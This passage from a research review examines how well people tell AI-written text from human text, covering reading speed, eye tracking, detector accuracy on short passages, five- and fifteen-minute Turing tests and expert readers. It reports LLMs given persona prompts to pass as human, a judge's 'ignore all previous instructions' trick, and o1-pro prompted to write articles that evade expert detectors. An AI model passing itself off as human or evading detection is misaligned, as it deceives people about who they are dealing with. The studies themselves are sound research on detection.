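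The figures also conflict. The fast and slow halves average about 52%, but the paper also reports that participants recognised 58.4% of AI content. These two numbers should be almost equal when nearly all the content is AI-written. The data come from the same online platform as the team's April news study, so the paper does not independently confirm the earlier result.

Loth and colleagues also looked for fatigue. Participants' accuracy at spotting false news fell from 71.2% in their first ten answers to 60.9% in answers 21 to 30, while their accuracy at judging origin (human or AI) stayed near 56%. Loth and colleagues suggest that judging truth is more tiring than judging origin. But participants averaged fewer than five judgements each, so only a minority can have reached the 21st. The early and late answers therefore come largely from different people. Accuracy on origin also had little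 room to fall, since it started close to chance.

In the other study, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Tabach asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work with help from a chatbot, and warned about half of them that an AI detector would check their work. Then 251 judges saw pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The fastest quarter of responses, which took under 10.6 seconds, picked it 48% of the time, and the slower responses picked it 55 to 57% of the time.

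This is weak evidence about detection speed. Most writers in both groups had pasted the chatbot's text almost word for word, so the question usually had no right answer. The fastest judges also had too little time to read the text properly. Judges saw the first 150 words of each piece and could not answer for ten seconds, and the fastest quarter answered within 0.6 seconds after that. Reading both previews in 10.6 seconds would have required about 1,700 words a minute, several times faster than most people read.

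One writer never messaged the chatbot, and judges picked that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. These results are the experiment's closest comparison of human text with AI text, but they depend on one person's style. Tabach found no fatigue effect, as judges' choices were almost the same early and late in a session.

### Slow reading or slow readers

Longer texts may contain more clues, and slower reading may find more of the clues in a given text. The evidence for the first claim is better. In the experiment by Ippolito and colleagues, the same students judged the same text at several lengths, so differences between people or texts cannot explain why they did better on longer versions. Having a second or third chance to think may explain some of the improvement. More recently, *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that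 one informed reader correctly judged 108 of 120 whole introductions to research papers. That result comes from a single reader, and the researchers did not test shorter extracts.

The evidence that slower reading helps comes from people who chose their own pace. Those who read slowly may also be more interested, better at the language or more familiar with chatbots, and any of these could make them more accurate. A slow judgement may also be due to the text as much as to the reader's care. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that LLM rewrites use longer and rarer words than the human originals, and a model trained to predict reading times predicted that readers would spend longer on each word of the rewrites.

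Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning reading times at random, for example ten seconds or a minute per text, and comparing hit rates and false alarm rates. No published experiment appears to have done this for judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

The nearest equivalent is a study of how well people judge whether news is true. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent 110 people three news headlines a day on their phones for two weeks. Each headline was an original, a paraphrase by GPT-4 or a version into which GPT-4 had inserted false information. Participants were randomly given either seven seconds or unlimited time to read each headline. They then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, with no time limit.

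Without a time limit, participants rated false headlines 1.09 points below true ones. With a seven-second limit, the gap shrank by about a quarter, to 0.82, almost entirely because false headlines seemed more believable. The same people read under both conditions, so differences between fast and slow readers cannot explain this result. Participants also rated GPT-4's paraphrases about as accurate as the originals.

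The result may not carry over to judging who wrote a text. Someone with more time to consider a headline can compare it with what they already know. Extra time is less useful to readers who have the wrong idea of what AI writing looks like, as many in the previous section did, and might only make them more confident in a mistaken judgement. This could explain why the Mechanical Turk workers in the experiment by Ippolito and colleagues were still at chance after five looks at the same text, and why the game players who had a guide improved. If so, slowing down would mainly help readers who have learned what to look for.

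### Eye-tracking studies

Eye tracking could show where readers hesitate and whether they notice something before they can say what it is, but researchers have rarely used it to study how people detect AI text. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants in total. Six asked people to tell AI content from real content, and all six used images or video, including faces and X-rays. The review covered work indexed by early July 2026 and excluded preprints. *Human Detection of AI-Generated Consumer Reviews* (Wojdynski, Okocha and Kim, 2025), a conference paper not included in the review, tracked people's eyes while they judged whether Yelp reviews were authentic.

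*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes a study that measured people's eye movements and physical responses as they read news articles. The readers were near chance at telling AI articles from human ones, yet machine learning models could predict an article's source from these measurements. According to the paper, this suggests that people process the two kinds of text differently even when they cannot tell them apart.

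This result could reflect difficult vocabulary rather than an unconscious suspicion of AI. If AI articles use longer and rarer words, readers' eyes will rest on those words for longer whoever wrote them, and a program could learn to recognise that pattern. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare human and AI texts of equal difficulty.

### How AI detectors do on short passages

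Tests of AI detectors help show how much evidence of authorship a short text contains. Much of this research uses passages of several hundred tokens. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review of the field, put the minimum for accurate classification at around 100 words. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), researchers cut essays of about 300 words to as few as 50. Every detector did worse as the essays got shorter, and all performed poorly at the shortest lengths.

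Detectors can do much better on short text under favourable conditions. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tested three detectors on extracts from scientific writing, training a separate version of each for every length. The results are AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one. This equals accuracy on pairs, so the conversion from the first section gives a rough accuracy on single texts.

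| Length of extract | Roughly how many words | AUC of the three detectors | Equivalent accuracy on single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 characters | 4 | 0.84 to 0.87 | 76 to 79% |
| 50 characters | 8 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 74 to 80% |
| 100 characters | 16 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 83 to 91% |
| 200 characters | 32 | 0.99 or higher | 96 to 99% |

On these extracts, 30 words were enough for a detector to be almost always right, whereas the students in the GPT-2 experiment were right only 71.4% of the time with about 150 words. The texts were different, so the two results are not directly comparable. The detectors were also trained on thousands of examples of the same genre and length, and a detector checking a stranger's message would not have had that training.

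The amount of text a detector needs also depends on the type of writing. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tested an easier case, in which the detector had access to the model that wrote the text. The detector's performance levelled off after 20 to 30 tokens for news and stories, but only after 50 to 100 for factual passages, because people and LLMs tend to state facts in similar ways.

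Short texts also make a detector's false alarm rate hard to control, as *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains. Many detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text and label it AI-written if the average is above a threshold. The average varies more by chance when the text has fewer tokens.

Suppose a developer sets a detector's threshold so that only 1% of 200-token human passages exceed it. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average human score. If tokens are independent, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, times as large for 20-token passages. The same threshold is then only 0.74 standard deviations above the average, and about 23% of human passages exceed it. Real tokens are not independent, so the true figure would differ. In some detectors the average score also changes with length, and short texts then lead to missed AI text instead of false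 accusations.

People shown only a dozen words mostly assumed a human author. This protects human writers from false accusations, but nearly all short AI text goes undetected. More skill may not help when there is so little text to judge, since even specialists could not reliably tell whether short Arabic tweets were written by people or AI. In a live chat, a reader who needs more text can ask another question.

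## Live chat tests with a time limit

In the three-party Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then says which is the person. Both partners try to seem human. In the two-party version, the judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine.

A three-party test should be easier for the judge than reading a finished text, such as a hotel review, because the judge can follow up an odd answer or type nonsense to see what comes back. The judge also knows that exactly one partner is a machine, so comparing the two is enough. A person chatting with a stranger online has no second partner for comparison and usually no warning that the stranger might be a machine.

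Researchers often stop the chat after five minutes, a limit that comes from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that this was a forecast, not a pass mark. Turing's standard was whether judges were wrong about the machine as often as they would be about a man pretending to be a woman.

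### Five-minute chats and the persona prompt

The best-known recent tests are in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), which expands on their 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people on Prolific. Each participant played four games as the judge and four as the human partner. Judges saw both chats on a split screen and could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The programs delayed their replies based on the length of the messages, because an instant paragraph would have revealed that a program wrote it.

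The researchers analysed 1,023 games. A typical chat had eight messages, so a judge usually saw about four answers from each partner.

They tested three LLMs and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Each LLM received a basic prompt explaining that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 also received a persona prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human.

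| Program | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges facing GPT-4.5 with the persona were right only 27% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They must have noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Their d′, the scale used in earlier sections, was about −0.9. Readers also did worse than chance, though by a smaller margin, on the AI-written profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected for seeming human.

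Jones and Bergen give a similar explanation, that a program can match judges' idea of how people chat more closely than a real person does. They add that the human partners might have done as well if they too had been told to play a slangy introvert.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven LLMs, so the 73% applies to a carefully prompted model. But anyone can reuse a prompt that works, and in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy" to make these models indistinguishable from people.

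### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions, though few did. The tactics themselves may help, or better judges may be more likely to try them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because LLMs have been trained on so much writing about them.

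When explaining their verdicts, judges most often mentioned writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Verdicts were more accurate when judges based them on how directly a partner handled questions, or on the partner not knowing something an AI would know. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent chatbot use predicted a judge's accuracy.

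The chats contained clues that the judges missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of these chats. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, picked the human in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% overall, but the persona prompt misled it too, cutting its accuracy from 96% to 59%. The prompt hardly changed GPTZero's accuracy, probably because GPTZero looks for statistical patterns in the wording, which a persona leaves largely intact. GPTZero did badly on ELIZA, which is not an LLM and produces very different text.

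### Tripling the time

Judges in the five-minute test had little time with each of their two partners, so Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific. Judges could not finish early, and a typical chat now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. The table compares the results with those of the earlier Prolific group.

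| Program picked as the human | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 76% | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% |

Judges were still no better than chance at telling either LLM from a person, and Jones and Bergen conclude that their original result did not depend on time pressure. But the extra time may have helped a little. Judges mistook GPT for a person less often than before, which could be due to the change of model. LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA were the same in both versions, however, and judges mistook each for a person about ten percentage points less often in the longer one. Either of these two drops alone could easily be luck, but both together would happen by chance only about one time in fifty, if every game counts as independent. The two versions also used different judges, recruited at different times, which could explain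 some of the difference.

Even if the whole improvement is real, fifteen minutes raised the accuracy of judges facing LLaMa-3.1 only from 35% to 44%. They were still right less than half the time, so the extra accuracy did not make them able to detect the program.

### A test with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues found almost the opposite, with 36 of 37 judges correctly identifying GPT-4-Turbo as the computer. Participants sat in supervised rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and judges could chat for as long as they liked. Each judge played once, using one laptop for each partner. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to say LLMs have passed the Turing test.

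The lack of a time limit explains little, though it is the most obvious difference. The median game lasted about 12 minutes, less than the 15 minutes that Jones and Bergen's later judges had. Longer games were not significantly more accurate, and judges were correct in all of the few games that ended within five minutes. Game length also doesn't show how quickly judges noticed the computer, since a judge could have been sure after two minutes and kept playing.

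Luck does not explain the result either, even though 37 games is a small sample. Judges who were guessing would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 36 or more verdicts right.

GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which probably explains some of the difference. But in earlier two-party tests that Jones and Bergen cite, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% when the models had a persona. A two-party test is easier for a model to pass, but these results suggest that models of that generation could be convincing with the right instructions.

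The prompt is the most likely main cause. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university, reply "in formal language for up to two sentences", and make frequent grammatical errors. Readers tend to associate a formal, impersonal style with machines, and formal language full of mistakes may look even odder. The closest match in Jones and Bergen's tests is GPT-4o without the persona, which the students correctly identified 83% of the time.

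That still leaves a gap between 83% and 97%, which differences between the judges may explain. The judges in Canterbury rehearsed the procedure and played a single game in a supervised room. Jones and Bergen's judges worked online and were wrong in 17 to 27% of their games with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Judges with that error rate were unlikely to reach 97% against any LLM.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result might apply to other LLMs, but Jones and Bergen's results are strong evidence against this for models with a good persona. Testing GPT-5 with the persona prompt in the Canterbury laboratory would check this directly.

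Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges were right in 16 of 37 games (43%). In the 15-minute chats, judges were right 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa-3.1. If the two sets of judges are comparable, both models also meet Turing's own standard.

### Chats with groups, friends and unlabelled partners

Other chat tests from 2026 are smaller or use weaker models. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people chatted for three minutes in groups of four that mixed people with small open models, then said which partners they thought were human. Their reported accuracy was 72%, but half of the partners they identified as human were AI. If the accuracy figure counts each partner separately, someone who labeled every partner AI would have scored the same.

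American middle-school students seem to have done better in a game described in *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026). Three students and three AI impostors, each imitating one of the students, chatted for 100 seconds at a time and then voted on who was AI. The students' votes were correct 79% of the time on the first day and 87% on the second. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a random vote in the first round would be right 60% of the time and every student could easily recognise their own impostor. Still, the students often asked shrewd questions, such as "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?", which only somebody in the room could answer.

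Friends also share knowledge that a program might lack. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an AI system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the real person and the system for up to ten minutes, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 games. With so few games, their true accuracy could be from about 43% to 82%. The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what someone had given the judge for a birthday, so friends in daily life have better ways to check.

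In the test closest to an ordinary chat, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*) had students play 50 rounds of a game in which one partner describes an abstract figure and the other picks it out. The instructions mentioned only a "partner", and students weren't asked whether it was a person or an AI until the end. With its ordinary prompt, GPT-5 was taken for a person by only 12% of its partners. When the researchers told it to be brief and to compare the figures with familiar things, such as a leaping dancer, 59% took it for a person. Real people were taken for people by 84% of their partners.

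Students who had never wondered about their partner could still answer correctly by thinking back, so the experiment does not show how many became suspicious during the game.

### Reading other people's chats

People often read online conversations without taking part, for example in the replies to a post. To test how well readers like these detect AI, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, showed 109 students 50 transcripts each, drawn from 500 in an earlier two-party Turing test. The students decided whether the judge in each transcript had been talking to a person or a program. They were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges themselves.

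Some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups of people, since the live judges came from social media. But the students were about as good as the live judges at identifying ELIZA and real people, and general carelessness would probably have lowered those scores too. They did worse only on the LLMs, taking the most convincing version of GPT-4 for a person 78% of the time, compared with 51% for the live judges.

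The students did worse on longer transcripts, even though these gave them more text to judge. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the original judges ended a chat early when something made the answer clear, so the short transcripts contained the best clues. The length of a finished chat is therefore a poor guide to how much people need to read to tell an AI from a human.

Ordinary readers would probably do worse, because these students were reading conversations in which somebody was asking questions to expose a machine, and an everyday exchange about a recipe contains no such questions.

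Expertise in the subject may not help readers much to detect AI text. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts in a style of counselling read therapy transcripts, two-thirds of which had an LLM as the therapist. They judged correctly whether the therapist was an LLM 56% of the time, and agreed with each other little more often than chance would predict.

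### People taken for machines

Judges also mistake people for programs. This error is called the confederate effect, after the hidden humans, or "confederates", in Turing test contests. In the 2003 Loebner Prize, a yearly competition for chatbots, each of the two hidden people received a rating of "definitely a machine" from at least one judge.

In a three-party test, every wrong verdict contains two mistakes, because a judge who picks the program as the human also labels the human a program. Researchers can measure the two mistakes separately by asking judges about one partner at a time.

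| Test | AI called AI | People called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and colleagues, best GPT-4 version, transcripts | 22% | 42% | −0.6 |
| Therapy transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 51% | 0.2 |
| Jones and colleagues, GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 88% | 16% | 2.2 |
| Jones and colleagues, GPT-5, humanlike prompt | 41% | 16% | 0.8 |

The counselling experts called about half of the human therapists AI. They may have expected mostly AI transcripts, or they may have mistaken a therapist's careful, professional phrasing for a chatbot's. The students in Rathi and colleagues' study often began by treating formality and good grammar as signs of AI, but many later became suspicious of too much slang. Either rule will mislabel some people as AI, since some write formally and others use a lot of slang.

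If one in ten chat partners were an AI with the humanlike prompt, and people judged as they did in the figure-describing game, nearly four in five of the partners they labeled AI would be human.

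## Practised readers and training

In Jones and Bergen's chat tests, frequent chatbot users were no better than other judges at spotting the program. However, researchers have found a few people who can tell almost every time whether a person or an AI wrote a finished article. These readers use LLMs for writing and editing, so they have spent a lot of time looking closely at LLM prose.

### Readers who write with LLMs

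For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half of the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, an LLM wrote another with the same title and subtitle and a similar length, so that readers could not judge by subject. Readers saw the articles one at a time, in random order, and labelled each one human or AI. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

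The researchers first asked five people to judge whether each of 60 articles was written by a human or by AI. GPT-4o had written half of them. Four of the five people never used LLMs, or used them only for tasks other than writing, and they did little better than guessing. The fifth edited LLM text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then hired four more people with experience like the fifth person's, and they did about as well on the same articles.

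The four non-experts caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged just over half of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. The five experts caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 3%, for a d′ of about 3.3. Nobody had trained the experts or told them which answers were wrong. The non-experts were nearly as confident as the experts (4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39).

Luck is unlikely to explain the experts' advantage, even with so few people. If experience made no difference, all four newly hired experts would outscore all four non-experts only about one time in 70. But the advantage may not come entirely from using LLMs, since people who edit and write for a living may have been unusually attentive readers before chatbots existed.

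The five experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong about only one. The researchers tested five AI detectors on the same articles, and only Pangram, a commercial one, did as well.

The panel's members were less accurate individually than as a group. Across all 300 articles, they caught an average of 87% of the AI-written ones and mistook 6% of the human-written ones for AI, so a single expert misjudged about one article in eleven. A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters when they make different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 99% of the time.

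The panel was also slow and expensive. Readers earned $2 an article, or roughly $15 to $30 an hour, which implies that they spent four to eight minutes on each article. A verdict from all five readers cost $10.

### The clues they used

The non-experts made some of the same mistakes as the ordinary readers described earlier. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which particular words LLMs overuse. They expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true. They attributed any neutral tone to AI and so mistook many human journalists' writing for AI text.

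Russell and colleagues sorted the experts' explanations by the kind of clue they mentioned. The table shows the most common kinds, including those from explanations of incorrect verdicts.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts expected of AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overuse of certain words, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Predictable patterns, such as "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three things |
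| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Hardly any mistakes, and few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, straightforward writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who are all equally formal and sound like the rest of the article |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

Each expert relied on a different mix of clues, which helps explain why their mistakes rarely coincided. One looked mainly at whether quotations sounded natural, and another at how specific the details were and why someone would have written the article. Only one noticed that the same names kept recurring, although about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included somebody called Emily or Sarah.

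These clues can also mislead experts. When they mistook human writing for AI text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the person had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". Vocabulary will become a less reliable clue if people keep picking up words from LLMs.

### How a strong reader failed

The five sets of articles were increasingly difficult. The second came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third from GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing. During the research, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The last two sets came from a more powerful version, o1-pro.

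For the final set, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for and combined the lists into a guidebook. They then told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone following the guidebook, so the articles were designed to evade these particular readers. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of AI articles the reader caught, and the second is the percentage of human articles the reader wrongly flagged as AI.

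| Source of the AI articles | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 87 / 7 | 90 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 13 | 93 / 7 | 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 / 0 | 87 / 10 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 10 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| o1-pro | 97 / 7 | 90 / 10 | 17 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
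| o1-pro, disguised | 90 / 23 | 87 / 10 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Reader 3 caught every article by Claude but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, and none of the disguised ones. Reader 3's explanations show that the o1-pro articles seemed human because they used contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually". Reader 3 never mentioned formality in explanations for the previous two sets, but did so in 67% of those for the o1-pro set and 83% of those for the disguised set.

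Reader 3 could not discover the problem, because nobody told the experts their scores. People who read AI text in daily life don't usually find out when they are wrong either, so a practised reader could lose the skill and stay just as confident in it.

Other experts had smaller problems. Reader 2 had never used Claude, relied heavily on vocabulary and did worst on Claude's articles, which tend to use different words. Reader 1 still caught disguised articles but wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in that set. Experts gave 15% of their verdicts on the disguised set the lowest confidence rating. The majority vote was still right about all 60 articles, so at least three of the other four readers caught each AI article that Reader 3 missed.

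### Specialists in nine languages

Wang and colleagues tested 19 people who either researched LLMs or worked with them. They ranged from final-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, and each judged texts in their native language. The 21 tasks covered nine languages and included news, student essays, Wikipedia articles and tweets. Average accuracy was 87.6%.

Most of these tasks were easier than those in Russell and colleagues' experiments. In 17 of the 21, the specialist saw a human text and an AI text together and had to pick the human one, and two others also involved comparing several texts. In the remaining two, specialists judged single texts, scoring 50.1% on Arabic tweets and 80% on Russian academic summaries. The specialist who judged the summaries chose correctly every time between two Russian news articles, although news may also be easier to judge than summaries.

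The specialists averaged about 91% on the 17 two-text tasks. The conversion from the first section puts that at roughly 82% on single texts, close to the actual Russian result. Russell and colleagues' experts scored about 95% on single GPT-4o articles, equivalent to 99% on pairs. This may be because professional articles of several hundred words give readers more evidence than many of Wang and colleagues' texts did.

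Accuracy depended heavily on the type of text. Specialists were right 98 to 100% of the time on answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, but a specialist in Vietnamese scored only 50.7% on Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLMs imitate Wikipedia well because it is so common in their training data. Tweets were hard to judge because they are short. The specialist caught only 15% of GPT-4o's tweets in Levantine Arabic.

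The specialists' most useful clues were often about content. People included exact numbers, dates, links and the names of real institutions, while LLMs wrote in general terms. Human texts also contained more cultural and religious detail and varied more in length, structure and mood. When the researchers described these differences in a prompt, the new LLM texts fully or partly closed the gap in more than half of cases, but still fell short on cultural detail and variety.

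### Training people to notice

Russell and colleagues' experts learned to detect AI text through their work, over months or years. Several researchers have tried to teach the same skill in a few minutes.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge stories, news articles and recipes, half of them by GPT-3. Without training, the workers were right 50% of the time. The researchers then tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new workers:

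- Instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. They scored 52%.
- Examples gave workers three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation. They scored 55%.
- Comparisons showed workers three pairs of texts, one human and one AI, with the same explanations. They scored 53%.

Only training with examples produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for any single type of text. Judging from the published figures, workers who saw examples caught about 50% of AI texts, up from 36%, while their false alarms rose by only a few percentage points. Training with comparisons also raised the share caught to about 50%, but false alarms rose by about eight points, so part of that gain came from workers being more willing to call any text AI. Workers who saw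 examples also commented less on grammar and style, and the share of their comments about content doubled to 50%.

This training used five-year-old methods on a model that predates ChatGPT, but a more recent attempt was no more successful. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked 252 British adults whether GPT-3.5 or doctors on Reddit had written replies to medical questions. Half of the participants first practised on three replies, learned whether they were right and saw notes pointing out signs such as repetition. The training made no detectable difference, and neither did having the illness discussed or living with someone who had it.

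However, each person judged only three replies, and the spread of scores suggests that the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of five percentage points, the size Clark and colleagues found. The topic had a larger effect, with participants right about 67% of the time on back pain and 47% on diabetes. GPT-3.5's replies about diabetes seemed warmer to participants, who took emotion as a sign of a human author.

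#### Immediate feedback

Longer practice worked better in the feedback experiment mentioned earlier, which *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of various Czech texts and told it to continue in the same style. They then showed 254 native Czech speakers, mostly students and graduates, about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation beside about 100 words of the real one. Participants tried to pick the human text in each of 20 pairs, three of which were attention checks.

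Half the participants learned after each pair which text was AI-written, with no explanation. The others saw their results only at the end. Participants with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without. These scores would correspond to about 61% and 54% accuracy on single texts.

The 65.1% includes people's early attempts, so it understates what they had learned by the end. According to the researchers' statistical model, each additional pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%. If that rate held, someone who began at 50% would reach about 73% by the twentieth pair. Individual results varied too much for that figure to be precise, but the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half, while the other group did not improve.

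Feedback also improved calibration, or how well confidence matched accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, at just over 4 out of 7. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they were most certain, and were then right less than half the time. People with feedback were much more accurate when they were certain.

Response times did not predict accuracy in either group after the researchers controlled for confidence and other factors. Both groups answered faster when they felt sure. Speed and confidence were therefore no reason to trust an answer from someone without feedback.

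Participants made these confident mistakes partly because they thought the more readable text in a pair was human. They found GPT-4o's text more readable in about 70% of pairs, so always choosing the less readable text as the human one would have beaten the average accuracy of both groups. Feedback weakened the belief that the more readable text was human but did not remove it.

Jakesch and colleagues had also told participants whether each answer was correct, and it did not help. The results may differ because of the texts. Their short AI profiles came from models trained on real profiles, so participants had little to learn from feedback. Milička and colleagues used an ordinary chatbot model with a short prompt, and seeing both texts together made the difference between them easier to learn. Players of the Real or Fake Text game also improved with practice when they had a guide and a reward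 for scoring well.

Milička and colleagues' participants did the task in one sitting, so the experiment does not show how long the improvement lasted. They also practised only on Czech text from GPT-4o. Reader 2's trouble with Claude suggests that some of what the participants learned may not help them detect text from another model.

### Other differences between readers

In Milička and colleagues' study, participants' self-reported frequency of LLM use did not predict their accuracy. Russell and colleagues asked a different question, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two studies. Someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every day without studying how it writes, while an editor who rewrites LLM drafts repeatedly sees the same habits and has to decide what is wrong with them. This comparison is only suggestive, because no experiment has assigned some people to edit LLM text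 for months and others to use chatbots for something else.

General reasoning ability makes a modest difference to how well people detect AI text. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) showed about 190 people short posts like those publications share on social media, some of them written by ChatGPT. Participants were right 57% of the time, with a d′ of 0.40. Those who scored higher on a test of abstract visual puzzles were better at telling ChatGPT's posts from human ones.

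This effect was small in practical terms, although Chein and colleagues call the relationship strong. A person who scored one standard deviation above average on the puzzles had a d′ about 0.17 higher, enough to raise accuracy by about three percentage points. In Russell and colleagues' study, the experts' d′ was 3.2 higher than the non-experts'. Empathy made no difference. Heavier users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI posts for human ones, which suggests that seeing more AI text online does not teach people to recognise it.

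Participants scored 78% when choosing between a human comment and an AI one. That is equivalent to about 71% when judging one text at a time, so the easier paired format explains only about a third of the gap between the two tasks. Human and AI comments were probably easier to tell apart than human and AI posts.

The best tenth of participants judged more than 70% of the posts correctly, and each had a d′ above 1. Some of them were probably lucky, as some top scorers are in any test, but the results suggest that a minority of the public has some real skill without special experience.

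Knowing the subject helps readers detect AI text less than knowing how LLMs write. In studies covered by Ramos's review, running coaches often could not tell AI training plans from those by human experts, and spine surgeons could not tell whether a person or an AI had written applicants' personal statements. In another study from the review, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5.

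### How well the skill would hold up elsewhere

The evidence for very high accuracy comes from few people. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts failed badly on a newer model, and with a sample that small, the share of such readers who would fail the same way could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Wang and colleagues had more readers, but 16 of the 21 tasks had only one judge each, so differences between tasks could reflect differences between judges.

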